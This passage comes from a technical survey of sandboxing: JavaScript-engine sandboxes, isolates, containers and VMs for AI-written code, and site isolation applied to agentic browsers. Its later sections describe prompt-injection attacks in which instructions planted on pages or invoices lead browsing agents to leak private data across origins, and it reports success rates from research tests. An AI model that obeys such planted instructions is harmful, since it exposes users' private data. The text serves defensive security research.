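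The validator doesn't need to analyse JavaScript or check whether an optimisation was correct. If a compiler wrongly removes the bounds check on a write, the validator may accept the code because a separate guard keeps the write inside the sandbox. The script can then damage its own engine, which Mohabi allows.

The validator also has to keep up with an engine that constantly adds and edits code. With ordinary page switching, it would have to recheck a whole page after every edit, since another thread could have changed any part of the page while it was writable. Mohabi uses dual mapping instead, and makes the second, writable address available only to the runtime outside the sandbox. An update takes three steps:

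1. The runtime makes the page non-executable at its address inside the sandbox.
2. It writes the new code through the outside address, and the validator checks that code alone.
3. It makes the page executable again inside the sandbox.

The write guards replace the separate process that de Mooij, who co-wrote Mohabi, thought dual mapping needed. They stop code in the sandbox from writing to the outside address, even if an attacker knows it. Rechecking whole pages had doubled Mohabi's slowdown, but with dual mapping, code updates added negligible overhead.

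During development, the validator caught mistakes that its designers had made. The engine filled unused space after compiled code with zeros, which an x86 processor reads as an unguarded write to memory. Some parts of the compiler bypassed the routine that added guards and produced unprotected jumps. The WebAssembly compiler's error handling could overwrite the register that holds the sandbox's base, which would have undermined every guard that used it. Experts who were trying to add every guard made these errors, so checking the compiler's output seems worthwhile even when nobody suspects its developers.

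### How much speed, and how much trusted code

Mohabi scored 24.43% lower than ordinary Firefox on Speedometer 3.1 and 24.82% lower on JetStream 2.2, which tests JavaScript and WebAssembly without the rest of the browser. Protecting function returns caused the largest drop, lowering the Speedometer score by 13% when used alone. The write guards alone lowered it by 6%. Turning off the JIT compilers lowers performance about twice as much as the whole sandbox does.

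The gain is a much smaller trusted computing base, meaning all the code that must be correct for a security guarantee to hold. Ordinary Firefox has to trust SpiderMonkey's 784,000 or so lines and every piece of machine code that the engine generates. The equivalent for Mohabi is:

| Trusted part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Runtime | 6,200 |
| Instruction decoder, including a generated lookup table | 3,170 |
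| Validator | 991 |
| Total | 10,361 |
| Total with the existing checks on data from the engine | 11,091 |

That is about one seventieth of the original. Other researchers have proved programs of this kind correct, and such a proof is much more realistic for a few thousand lines of code than for a complete engine.

The final total will be larger, because the checks on data are incomplete. Sharma and colleagues wrote them for examples such as the table of image pointers, not for everything Firefox accepts from the engine. Where a check is missing, a compromised engine could pass Firefox a false value and cause Firefox itself to corrupt memory. The double fetches in V8 suggest that finding every place that needs a check will be difficult. Sharma and colleagues call full coverage an open problem and suggest narrowing the connection between engine and browser.

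The two sandboxes compare as follows:

| | V8 Sandbox | Mohabi |
|---|---|---|
| What is inside | V8's heap and its buffers | SpiderMonkey, except for a small part of the garbage collector |
| What confines a write | Stored offsets and table indices | A guard before each write |
| Independent check of compiled machine code | Proposed | Yes |
| Slowdown on Speedometer | About 1% | 24.43% |
| Status | In Chrome for billions of users | Research prototype for x86-64 processors |

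Sharma and colleagues argue that Mohabi's boundary is easier to secure because fewer kinds of data cross it and a program generates much of the connecting code. They describe several V8 Sandbox bugs that Mohabi would have contained. They also examine a few SpiderMonkey bugs that Mozilla fixed in April 2026, after the prototype was complete, and conclude that the prototype would have confined the damage from all of them.

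Mohabi's designers made these comparisons themselves, although Groß commented on the part about V8. Years of attacks and paid bug hunting uncovered the V8 Sandbox's 150 bugs, and Mohabi hasn't faced either. The prototype also uses a version of Firefox from 2023. Mohabi's design seems stronger on paper because it doesn't have to trust the compilers, but its designers accept that only long use in a real browser would show how secure it is.

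It is also unclear whether a browser maker would accept a 24% slowdown. Mozilla removed page switching to make some pages load a few per cent faster. Google chose a boundary that it could ship with a 1% slowdown and has been strengthening it since.

Processors may eventually enforce part of the sandbox. *V8 Sandbox* (saelo, 2024; saelo is Groß's user name) proposes that the processor block writes outside the sandbox while it runs a script's compiled code, so that an address miscalculated by the compiler can't cause one. Memory protection keys could do this, but the engine would have to change permissions every time a script called one of the browser's functions. Groß estimates that each change could take more than 100 processor cycles, well above Lehmann's earlier estimate of about 20, and considers that much too slow. By 2025 Groß had a working prototype that used these keys, and expected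 more from a feature planned for future ARM processors.

### A checker for code from a language model

Mohabi's validator can enforce limits on untrusted code, whether it was produced by a compiler, an attacker or a language model. This is useful for agents because a model is too large and unpredictable to verify, while verifying a checker of a few thousand lines might be manageable. The checker remains as reliable when the model improves or changes its behaviour, provided the checker has no bugs for a more capable model to find.

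The validator is small because the compilers put a fixed pattern before each write, so it only has to check for that pattern rather than work out where an arbitrary program might write. It rejects any code without the pattern, including code that would have been harmless. Ordinary Python scripts have no such pattern for a filter to check.

To get the same advantage, an agent's developers would have to make the model write code in a form that is easy to check. For the invoices, this could be a very small language with operations to read the amounts in one folder, do arithmetic and return a number. The checker would reject any program that used any other operation, and the model could try again, so a wrong rejection would delay the task by a few seconds. This wouldn't work for a coding agent that has to run an existing project, but developers could compile some of the project's programs with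 guards and validate the result, as Mohabi does with the C++ parts of SpiderMonkey.

The V8 and Mohabi sandboxes restrict writes but let the engine read the rest of its process. That is acceptable if the process contains only one site's data, but agents need more protection. An agent's developers can keep secrets out of the process, as Anthropic does with its tokens, or guard reads too. In tests on ordinary compiled programs, Mohabi's tools slowed execution by 6.6% when they guarded reads and writes in a small sandbox, and by 5.9% when they guarded only writes in a large one. Guarding reads may therefore add little overhead for this kind of program, although neither test involved a browser.

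V8's method of testing its sandbox should also work for AI agents. A special build of V8 gives testers full control of the memory inside the sandbox, so they can test it without waiting for someone to find a new engine bug. Any memory corruption outside the sandbox counts as a failure. An agent's developers can likewise run hostile scripts directly in its sandbox, without first finding a prompt that makes the model write them. If they only test whether the model refuses to write such scripts, they learn very little about how the sandbox would handle one.

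A validator checks only what code can reach, so it doesn't catch code that produces the wrong result. Mohabi would run a script that calculates a wrong total, since the script writes only to its own memory. A program in the small invoice language would likewise pass the check if it skipped a supplier. To detect the mistake, the harness would need a record of which invoices the bookkeeper wanted included, and the code doesn't contain that information.

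## Isolates, containers and virtual machines for AI-written code

Most agents write Python, JavaScript or shell commands rather than a language small enough for a checker to verify, so their developers have to isolate the code while it runs. The isolation methods now in use differ mainly in which trusted software a hostile script can attack directly.

An ordinary program opens files and sends data by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and every other program. A bug in how the kernel handles a call may let the program take over the machine. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but still lets it call the machine's kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles most calls itself. A virtual machine runs a complete second kernel on simulated hardware, and a program called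 a hypervisor separates it from the host computer. A script in a V8 isolate can't make system calls unless it first exploits a flaw in V8.

| Boundary | What starts | What the code can call directly | What the code gets | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 isolate | A new instance of V8 in a running process | V8 and the functions the harness provides | Data that the harness passes in | The harness can discard the isolate |
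| Operating-system sandbox | One restricted process | The computer's own kernel | The computer's real files and tools, within limits | The process ends, but its changes to files stay |
| Container | A group of restricted processes | The host's kernel | A prepared set of files and programs | The operator deletes or reuses the container |
| gVisor container | The same, plus gVisor's kernel | gVisor's kernel | The same as a container | The same as a container |
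| Virtual machine | A complete second operating system | The second kernel and the simulated hardware | A virtual disk and any shared folders | The operator deletes or reuses it, but changes in shared folders stay |

### Cloudflare's isolates

Cloudflare reuses browser technology directly. It has run its customers' scripts in V8 isolates for eight years, with many isolates in each process. Its Dynamic Workers let one of these scripts start another from code a model has just written. They entered open beta on 24 March 2026, according to *Cloudflare says containers are too slow for AI agent sandboxing*.

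The harness passes in the code as text, together with the functions it may call, and can turn off network access with one setting. V8 then creates an isolate, usually on the same machine as the harness and often on the same thread. This is fast because the process and the engine are already running. Varda and colleagues report that an isolate takes a few milliseconds to start and uses a few megabytes of memory, compared with hundreds of milliseconds and hundreds of megabytes for a typical container. These are the vendor's own figures, from the post that announced the product. *Running untrusted code on Cloudflare*, a comparison by Lumenize, a Cloudflare user, lists a larger difference in start-up time, about 1 millisecond for an isolate and 2 to 3 seconds for Cloudflare's containers. It also lists memory limits of 128 MB for an isolate and 12 GB for a container.

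Varda and colleagues concede that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, and that an isolate therefore needs other defences. Chrome's main defence is to give each site its own process. Cloudflare doesn't do the same for every customer. According to its *Security model*, each machine hosts thousands of customers, most of whose scripts run rarely and briefly, and strict process isolation could easily take ten times as much processor time. Because customers can share a process, a V8 bug could expose one customer's data to another's script.

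### The layers around V8

Cloudflare also uses the V8 Sandbox, but Chrome's one-terabyte version didn't suit its servers, because a Linux process on most of them has only 128 terabytes of address space. Cloudflare paid for a change to V8 that allows many sandboxes in one process, and it reserves 8 GB for each. About 16,000 sandboxes of that size would fit in a process's address space. Cloudflare currently puts one isolate in each sandbox.

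V8 normally leaves 32 GB empty on either side of a sandbox, in case a corrupted array runs past the end of the sandbox. If Cloudflare left a 32 GB gap between neighbouring sandboxes, only about 3,300 would fit in a process. Corry and Gupta describe how Cloudflare instead uses memory protection keys, so that each isolate can access only memory labelled with its own key.

V8 has about 12 keys available for this. When Cloudflare assigned them at random, two isolates had the same key one time in 12, so the processor stopped about 92% of attempts to read another isolate's heap. Cloudflare now packs the sandboxes side by side and assigns the keys in rotation. With 12 keys and 8 GB sandboxes, sandboxes with the same key start 96 GB apart. A corrupted array can reach only 32 GB, so the processor stops any access from it to another sandbox. The keys don't help against an attacker who can already run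 their own machine code, because that code can turn the keys off.

Cloudflare puts a second sandbox around the whole process to contain such an attacker. After the runtime loads, and before it accepts any customer's script, the process gives up all access to files and the network. An ordinary container can't be this strict because it has to read its program from disk. The process can communicate only with helper programs on the same machine. One of them fetches customers' code and releases a script only if the process presents that script's encryption key.

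Cloudflare also runs several copies of the runtime on each machine and separates customers by how much it trusts them. A customer on the free plan never shares a process with a large company. A script gets its own process if it uses a riskier feature, such as V8's debugger, which has had less security testing than the rest of the engine. Cloudflare uses separate measures against Spectre, an attack that reads memory through side effects in the processor.

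Most of this protection is specific to Cloudflare's service, so a developer who copies the basic design doesn't get it. Cloudflare warns that workerd, the open-source version of its runtime, is "not a hardened sandbox", and tells people to run possibly malicious code inside something stronger, such as a virtual machine.

### Anthropic's three designs

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, has complained that sandbox products rarely come with enough documentation to judge them. He praised Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, as an exception. It describes a different boundary for each of three products.

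Code that the model writes in Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, runs in a gVisor container on the company's servers. The code can't reach the user's computer, and its files last for one session. The main risks are therefore to Anthropic's systems and to other users.

Claude Code has to work with a developer's real files and tools, so it uses an operating-system sandbox (Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux). Nothing has to boot, and Anthropic ranks this as the quickest of its three designs. But the harness runs outside the sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three faults in which Claude Code acted on a project's contents before the developer had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a project's settings could make a command run as soon as Claude Code started. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code wait until the developer agrees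 before reading such settings.

Cowork is for office workers and runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user chooses which folders to share with the virtual machine, and can make each one read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Anthropic chose a stronger boundary than Claude Code's because Claude Code relies partly on developers to judge requests for exceptions, and most office workers can't read shell commands.

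The first version of Cowork kept the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so no program outside could grant an exception. This made the product unreliable, because the agent couldn't respond if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness out and left only code execution inside. Companies also objected that their security software couldn't observe activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

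### OpenAI's sandbox for Windows

Codex, like Claude Code, uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, according to OpenAI. Windows has no ready-made equivalent. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why OpenAI rejected the alternatives. AppContainer, the built-in application sandbox, suits programs whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may run any tool on the computer. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have cut Codex off from the developer's files and tools, and home editions of Windows don't include it.

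OpenAI's first prototype for Codex on Windows blocked network access by changing settings that most programs check before connecting, but a program could ignore those settings and connect anyway. In the final design, Codex creates two extra Windows user accounts and runs each command under one of them. The Windows firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of the accounts, whatever program runs there. Creating the accounts requires administrator rights, which OpenAI had hoped to avoid.

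OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that developers who build their own agents use isolated machines, such as virtual machines, and give separate environments to users who must not share data.

### How much of the host each boundary exposes

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products on one server. Three use microVMs (virtual machines with most of the simulated hardware removed), one is gVisor, and one uses ordinary containers. They counted how many different system calls each product made to the host while running a simple command, checked whether code inside could read each of 28 details about the host, and collected the flaws published in the 24 months to May 2026.

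| Boundary | Different system calls on the host | Host details exposed, out of 28 | Published flaws | Flaws that might allow an escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVMs (three products) | 5 to 22 | 0 or 1 | 0 to 2 each | 0 to 2 each |
| gVisor | 33 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Container | 57 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The flaw counts leave out the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 flaws in the same period. Code in a container can reach many of these flaws in the host's kernel. In a virtual machine, a kernel flaw normally gives an attacker control of only the guest kernel, and reaching the host requires a separate flaw in the hypervisor.

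These results support the usual ranking, but a product's settings can remove much of the difference. The container product ran with a setting that turned off several of Docker's standard protections, so a stricter container would do better. One of the microVM products let code inside it use the processor's virtualisation features, which exposed more of the host. The microVM engine with no published flaws also has no public programme for finding them, so their absence is weak evidence that it is secure. The study assumes a single operator on their own server, and doesn't cover V8 isolates or attacks by one customer on another.

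A shared kernel can also fail without an attack. DeepSeek runs millions of sandboxes a day to train and test its models. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that an agent's ordinary text search through the whole file system triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so they don't share the physical machine's kernel.

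### Start-up time and overhead

Published start-up times come from different machines and workloads, so comparisons between them are rough. *Tracekit Box* (2026) cites boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds for Firecracker, a widely used microVM program. Varda and colleagues report similar times for containers, so the largest gap seems to be between isolates and the other two.

Virtual machines take more memory than containers. Huang and colleagues have run 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server. Agents leave the processor idle most of the time while they wait for the model, and about 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used at most 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. But a waiting sandbox still holds its memory, and half of DeepSeek's sandboxes lasted longer than about 15 minutes.

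Booting may also be a small part of the wait. *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times to loading software packages and data, so it starts scripts from saved copies of memory in which the packages are already loaded. This shortened both start-up and total times in its tests on 15,000 scripts. DeepSeek had a similar problem with the files that each container needs. In a test with 8,192 containers, the work took more than 60 minutes when every container first downloaded all its files, and about 35 minutes when it fetched them as needed. In DeepSeek's samples, containers read only 4% to 13% of the data.

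The user notices even less of the overhead because the model is slow. *Airlock* (2026) measured its own sandbox with OpenClaw, an AI agent. Local work took 33% longer, rising from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task, but the total wait rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because calls to the model took more than 70% of the total. Saving a few hundred milliseconds on the sandbox therefore makes little difference to one bookkeeper. A company that runs millions of short scripts a day has more reason to reduce the overhead because it pays for the memory and processor time.

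### Fresh sandboxes or stronger ones

The best security argument for isolates is that they need so few resources that each can be used for one task and then discarded. Varda and colleagues point out that developers are tempted to keep slow containers running and reuse them for several tasks. Anything an earlier task left behind, such as a changed file or a running process, can then affect the next one. DeepSeek reuses containers for its shortest jobs, and Huang and colleagues describe the cleanup between jobs as best-effort.

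Supporters of virtual machines reply that these machines expose less of the host and run software in any language. Each job can also have a new virtual machine. *Tracekit Box* starts a new microVM for every job, which is practical if a job lasts minutes. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter sandbox built from Linux features, argues that containers and microVMs add too much overhead for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds.

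The two arguments concern different failures. A fresh sandbox protects a task from whatever ran before it, while a strong boundary protects everything outside from the task that is running now. A script that exploits a V8 bug can escape an isolate created two milliseconds earlier, and a file planted by an earlier task can remain in a reused virtual machine because the hypervisor won't remove it. Starting a new virtual machine for every task gives both kinds of protection, and isolates make most sense when there are too many tasks to do that.

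Cloudflare sells both isolates and containers. It accepts that coding agents "genuinely need containers", and it describes the isolation of its container-based sandbox as equivalent to a virtual machine's. Cloudflare's *Project Think* arranges the options as a ladder from a plain file workspace through isolates to a full sandbox. Its *Your agent needs a computer, not a container* describes a package that gives isolates and containers the same files and lets the agent choose where to run each job.

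Letting the agent choose between an isolate and a container is convenient, but a planted instruction could influence the choice. If only the container has network access, an attacker could get that access by adding a line to an invoice that persuades the model the job needs Linux. The harness should therefore determine which environments a task may use, or give them all the same permissions.

### The invoice script and a software build

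An isolate is a good fit for processing forty text invoices. The harness can provide one function that lists the invoices and another that reads one, with no network access. The model writes a few lines of JavaScript, the isolate returns a number, and the harness discards the isolate. The script can't search the disk for passwords because it has no function for opening other files.

An operating-system sandbox would also work, and the model could use Python. But the default settings in Claude Code and Codex let a script read almost the whole computer, so someone would have to limit reading to the invoice folder. A virtual machine could share only that folder, read-only, without anyone having to list what to exclude. It would take longer to start, but that hardly matters for one job. Scanned invoices would probably rule out a simple isolate, because text-recognition software is usually a large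 native program.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair an accounting program. The agent has to install packages, compile the program and run its tests. An isolate can't run these steps, because the compiler and many installation scripts are ordinary Linux programs. gVisor can run most such programs, but *Sandlock* notes that build tools may run slowly or fail if they depend on details of system calls.

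An operating-system sandbox lets a build use the developer's installed tools and run at nearly full speed. A malicious package in the sandbox would have access to the computer's kernel and most of its readable files, though the sandbox would limit where it could write or send data. In a virtual machine, the same package would have access only to the project unless it exploited a hypervisor flaw.

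Compatibility can still be a problem. *SideKernel* (2026) tested five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, including its own, on 23 ordinary capabilities. SideKernel and Docker's sandbox passed 19, and the other three passed 12. A virtual machine seems the better choice if the agent works unattended or installs unfamiliar packages. For small changes to a familiar project, a developer may reasonably prefer the operating-system sandbox.

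### Which browser lessons depend on the engine

The V8 Sandbox, Mohabi's guards, protection keys between isolates and the measures against compiler bugs matter most where a JavaScript engine is the boundary. If the invoice script instead ran as JavaScript inside a virtual machine, an attacker who exploited V8 could run machine code in that virtual machine. A Python script there could normally do the same without an exploit, by loading a compiled library, so hardening the engine would add very little protection.

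JIT hardening also matters if the sandboxed code shares the host's kernel and can load BPF programs. In a virtual machine, the code would reach the guest kernel's BPF compiler instead of the host's.

Whichever boundary they use, developers should put a second sandbox around the first in case it fails, keep credentials outside, install fixes quickly and test the boundary with hostile scripts.

A program has to use the same object it checked, as the double fetches in V8 showed. This matters when Cowork shares a folder with a virtual machine, because a file in the folder can be a link to somewhere else on the disk. If Cowork checks the link's name before working out where the link leads, code in the virtual machine can reach files outside the folder.

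The newest part of a sandbox deserves the most suspicion. Edge's JIT server and the DrumBrake interpreter both introduced flaws of their own. Anthropic similarly reports that its hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters proved dependable, while the network proxy its engineers wrote themselves let data out. A small company that builds an agent should probably use an established boundary and spend its review time on the code that connects that boundary to the harness.

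Isolates, containers and virtual machines do not separate data inside the same sandbox. If an accounting firm puts two clients' invoices in one virtual machine, a script written for the first client can read the second client's files without escaping the virtual machine.

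## Site isolation and its extension to AI agents

An accounting firm can avoid this by giving each client a separate virtual machine. Browsers had the same problem on a much larger scale. For about ten years, their sandboxes protected the computer from web pages, but pages from different sites could share one renderer process and its memory. In 2018, Chrome gave each site its own process on desktop computers, which is called site isolation. Browser makers are now trying to extend it to AI agents, although much of an agent's work is carrying data from one site to another.

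### The same-origin policy

Someone who has logged in to a bank in one browser tab may open a stranger's page in another. The same-origin policy stops scripts on the stranger's page from reading the bank's page or its stored data. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as a page's scheme (such as "https"), host name and port (a number that identifies one service on the host). A script can read another page's data only if all three match.

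A site is a coarser unit, made up of the scheme and the registered domain. For a page with the scheme "https", the host shop.example.com and port 443, the two units compare as follows:

| Second page | Same origin? | Same site? |
|---|---|---|
| Another page with the same scheme, host and port | Yes | Yes |
| The same host on port 8080 | No | Yes |
| The host help.example.com | No | Yes |
| The same host with the scheme "http" | No | No |

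The policy has deliberate gaps. A page can show images and run scripts from other origins. It can also display a whole page from another origin in a frame, although neither page's scripts can read the other page. The policy doesn't restrict users, so a person may copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it anywhere.

### Why a shared process was not enough

Before site isolation, Chrome relied on the renderer process, which also ran the pages' scripts, to keep sites apart. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains that an attacker could bring a bank's page into this process by loading it in a frame or a pop-up window. If the attacker then took over the renderer through an engine bug, they could skip the origin check and read the bank's page from memory. They could also impersonate the bank by sending false messages to the browser process, the privileged main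 process that holds cookies and saved passwords.

Spectre, which became public in January 2018, made the problem more urgent because it needs no bug in the browser. It exploits speculation by the processor, which resembles speculation by a JIT compiler. At a bounds check, the processor predicts the result and starts on the next instructions early. If the prediction was wrong, it discards their results, but those instructions may already have loaded data into the cache, a small, fast memory, and this affects how long later reads take. By timing those reads, JavaScript code can infer what the discarded instructions read, including data beyond the end of an array, even if the compiler kept every bounds check.

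Browser makers first tried to prevent the measurement. They made the clocks available to scripts less precise, in some cases rounding them to a millisecond, and withdrew a form of shared memory that scripts could use as a clock. Reis and colleagues considered this defense weak because attackers can build a clock in many other ways and can amplify small delays until a coarse clock can detect them.

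V8's engineers also changed their compilers to limit what a script could read during speculative execution. The changes slowed some programs by up to 15% and didn't cover every variant of the attack, so they concluded that this approach was impractical.

Site isolation keeps other sites' sensitive data out of a script's process, because the script may be able to read everything there. Where site isolation was on, this stronger boundary made the JIT compiler's Spectre protections unnecessary, so Chrome removed them and restored precise clocks and shared memory.

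### How Chrome separates sites

Chrome locks each renderer process to one site, though several tabs from that site can share a process. Its engineers chose sites over origins because up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that lets pages on different hosts of the same domain be treated as one origin while running. Those pages would have stopped working if Chrome had put the hosts in separate processes.

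A frame from another site also runs in its own process. This was the most disruptive change, because browser engines had assumed that a whole page was in one process. Even searching a page for a word had to change. The browser process now collects matches from each frame's process and combines them, without revealing to one site whether the word appeared in another site's frame.

Separate processes alone would not have protected the data. A hostile page can use the address of a bank's data file as the source of an image. The image would fail to appear, but the file's contents would already be in the hostile page's process. Chrome therefore checks responses before delivering them, and withholds HTML, JSON and XML from other sites unless those sites allow the access. These formats carry documents and data, which a page has no legitimate need to load as images or scripts.

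But web servers often mislabel their files. For example, many working scripts are labeled as HTML. Chrome therefore also inspects the start of each response and lets it through if the contents don't match the label. With this check, the filter blocks less than 1% of responses, whereas it would block 20% if it relied on labels alone.

The browser process records which site each renderer belongs to and refuses a renderer's requests for another site's cookies, passwords or stored data. An uncompromised renderer never makes such a request, so the browser process can treat one as a sign of an attack and shut the renderer down.

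Browser extensions were an exception to site isolation. Their scripts ran inside the page's renderer but could request data from many other sites. The browser process couldn't distinguish an extension's request from one forged by an attacker in the same renderer. In 2019, Google was moving these requests into a separate process that ran each extension's own code. Some AI agents are also extensions, and they have since had a similar problem.

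### Costs and limits

Site isolation took five years and changed or added about 450,000 lines of code. Reis and colleagues measured its effect on Chrome users over two weeks in October 2018:

| Measure | Without site isolation | With site isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
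| Time until a page shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same after pressing "back" or "forward", 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Site isolation raised total memory use by 9% to 13%. The number of processes rose much more, but each process had less to do. Page loads slowed by at most 2.25% because Chrome starts a new process while it waits for the network and keeps a spare one ready. Going back to an earlier page slowed down more because Chrome often has that page stored, so there is no network wait during which to start the process. Individual pages can exceed these averages. One page that needed ten processes used 89% more memory when opened alone.

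Google accepted these drawbacks because Spectre was severe and the alternatives were poor. Mozilla later dropped page switching over a slowdown of a few per cent, probably because its benefit was smaller.

The benefit of site isolation was also visible in bug reports. Between 2014 and 2018, researchers reported 94 Chrome bugs that let one site read another site's pages, a type of bug that site isolation contains. Chrome received nine reports of bugs that bypassed the same-origin policy in the six months before site isolation launched and two in the six months after.

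Reis and colleagues list several limits of site isolation. Different hosts within one site can still share a process. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues cite Spook.js, a later Spectre-type attack that exploits this sharing if the attacker can publish a page under the victim's domain. Images, video, scripts and style sheets from other sites still enter the page's process, and the filter lets through sensitive responses whose format it can't confirm. Site isolation also depends on the operating system and the processor to keep processes apart. In 2019, it hadn't reached phones, which have less memory to spare.

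### Spectre and isolates that share a process

Cloudflare runs many customers' scripts as V8 isolates in one process, an arrangement close to the one Chrome abandoned. A Spectre-type attack could in principle let one customer's script read another's data even if V8 had no bugs. Memory protection keys don't fully prevent this, because one variant of Meltdown, a related family of processor attacks, can read memory the keys protect on vulnerable processors.

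According to its published security model, Cloudflare freezes the clock while a script is calculating and prevents scripts from starting extra threads to build their own clock. It can also move a suspicious script into a separate process.

A stopped clock is much stricter than the rounded clocks that browsers tried. It is also more practical on a server, where a script that answers a request rarely needs to time its own calculations. The objection to the browsers' approach still applies in part, because removing the known clocks doesn't prove there are no others.

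The safest response for an agent is to move valuable data out of the process that runs untrusted code, as Chrome did. An isolate may share a process with the harness, in which case a Spectre-type attack could read any credentials kept there.

### Agents that cross sites

Site isolation assumes that data moves between sites only when the sites consent or the user moves it. An agentic browser, which has a built-in AI agent, breaks this assumption. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reports that Google launched such an agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026. The agent can, for example, open several airline and hotel sites and compare their prices.

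The sites still run in separate processes, but everything the agent reads goes into one prompt and can influence what it types next. The agent also acts on sites where the user has logged in. Google's help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, warns that planted instructions could trick the agent into posting private information from e-mails on a public website.

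Wang and colleagues measured how often this type of leak happens. They had agents handle private data on one imitation website and then do a harmless task on another, where the researchers had planted instructions to reveal the data. With the agentic browser BrowserOS and the model GPT-5.4, manually written instructions succeeded in 3% to 42% of runs on pages imitating Reddit, depending on the type of data. On imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole page, they succeeded in 81% to 100%. OpenAI and others have since released newer models, so these rates may be out of date.

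Without the planted instructions, agents that visited the two sites one after the other leaked nothing. When the second page instead contained the first in a frame, and the user asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in a text box, BrowserOS copied the frame's private data into the second site's text box in every run. The agent arguably did what the user had asked, but users can't easily see which parts of a page come from which origin, and under the same-origin policy they had never needed to know.

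### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's design limits which origins the agent can use for a given task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) announced the design, called Agent Origin Sets. Chrome keeps two lists for each session: read-only origins, where the agent can read pages, and read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. If a page contains a frame from an origin on neither list, Chrome doesn't pass the frame's contents to the model.

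Parker's example is an agent that collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping cart on another. With the full design, the recipe site could be read-only and the shop read-writable. An instruction planted in the recipe might still make the agent order the wrong goods, but it couldn't make the agent post the user's address in the recipe's comments, because the agent can't type there. The agent could also leak data by putting it in a web address and opening that address, so Chrome restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

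The model that plans the task proposes origins, and a separate gating function decides whether each is relevant. The gating function never sees page content, so a web page can't give it instructions directly. But it does receive the planner's proposals, which a page may have influenced. Suppose a bookkeeper asks the agent to "sort out this invoice", and a line on the supplier's site leads the planner to propose access to the bookkeeper's mailbox. Mail could well be relevant to such a vague request, so the gating function might approve it.

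Google first built a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable list. The company wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before refining them. Parker's announcement does not specify how that version treats a site the agent only needs to read.

Few public sources have appeared since then, and they leave it unclear whether Google has shipped the full design. Chromium's source code (2025) includes a setting that checks an agent's moves to other origins, but the code doesn't establish whether Chrome turns it on by default. In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome was limiting agents to origins relevant to the task, but didn't mention a separate read-only list.

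### Seven agentic browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. They built small test websites, opened them in each browser, and asked the agent to summarise pages, report what was in other tabs and fill in text boxes. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode.

| Agent | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types text when the user asks |
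|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through its chat memory | With permission |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

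An agent that can type as well as read frames can carry data from one origin to another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this on Atlas in agent mode. In one test, a page obtained the contents of a cross-origin frame, and in another, a frame obtained the contents of the page around it. The second case seems more worrying because advertisements are often cross-origin frames.

The agents in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet refused to follow the test pages' instructions. The researchers attribute this to the models' training, and the browsers would have allowed the transfer. In these products, the barrier between origins is therefore only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. Claude for Chrome carries an additional risk because it can run its own JavaScript inside any page.

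The study used simple instructions and harmless test pages, so it shows which transfers the browsers permitted and doesn't measure how often real attacks succeed. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. The products may have changed since February.

The agents with the tightest limits had the fewest capabilities. Firefox sent its model only the text of the main page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. Copilot in Edge could read every open tab but couldn't act on any page. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On their project page, last updated in April, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise only caution.

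### Agents that trust the renderer

Lee and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, examined a different weakness. They assumed an attacker had already taken over the renderer process showing a hostile page, and asked whether the agent would help the attacker reach other sites. They studied two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven extensions that add an agent to Chrome. They didn't test Atlas, Comet or Chrome's own agent.

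All nine products separate the agent from web pages in a similar way. A privileged process receives the user's instructions and communicates with the model, while each page stays in its own renderer. The two sides exchange messages because the agent needs the pages' contents.

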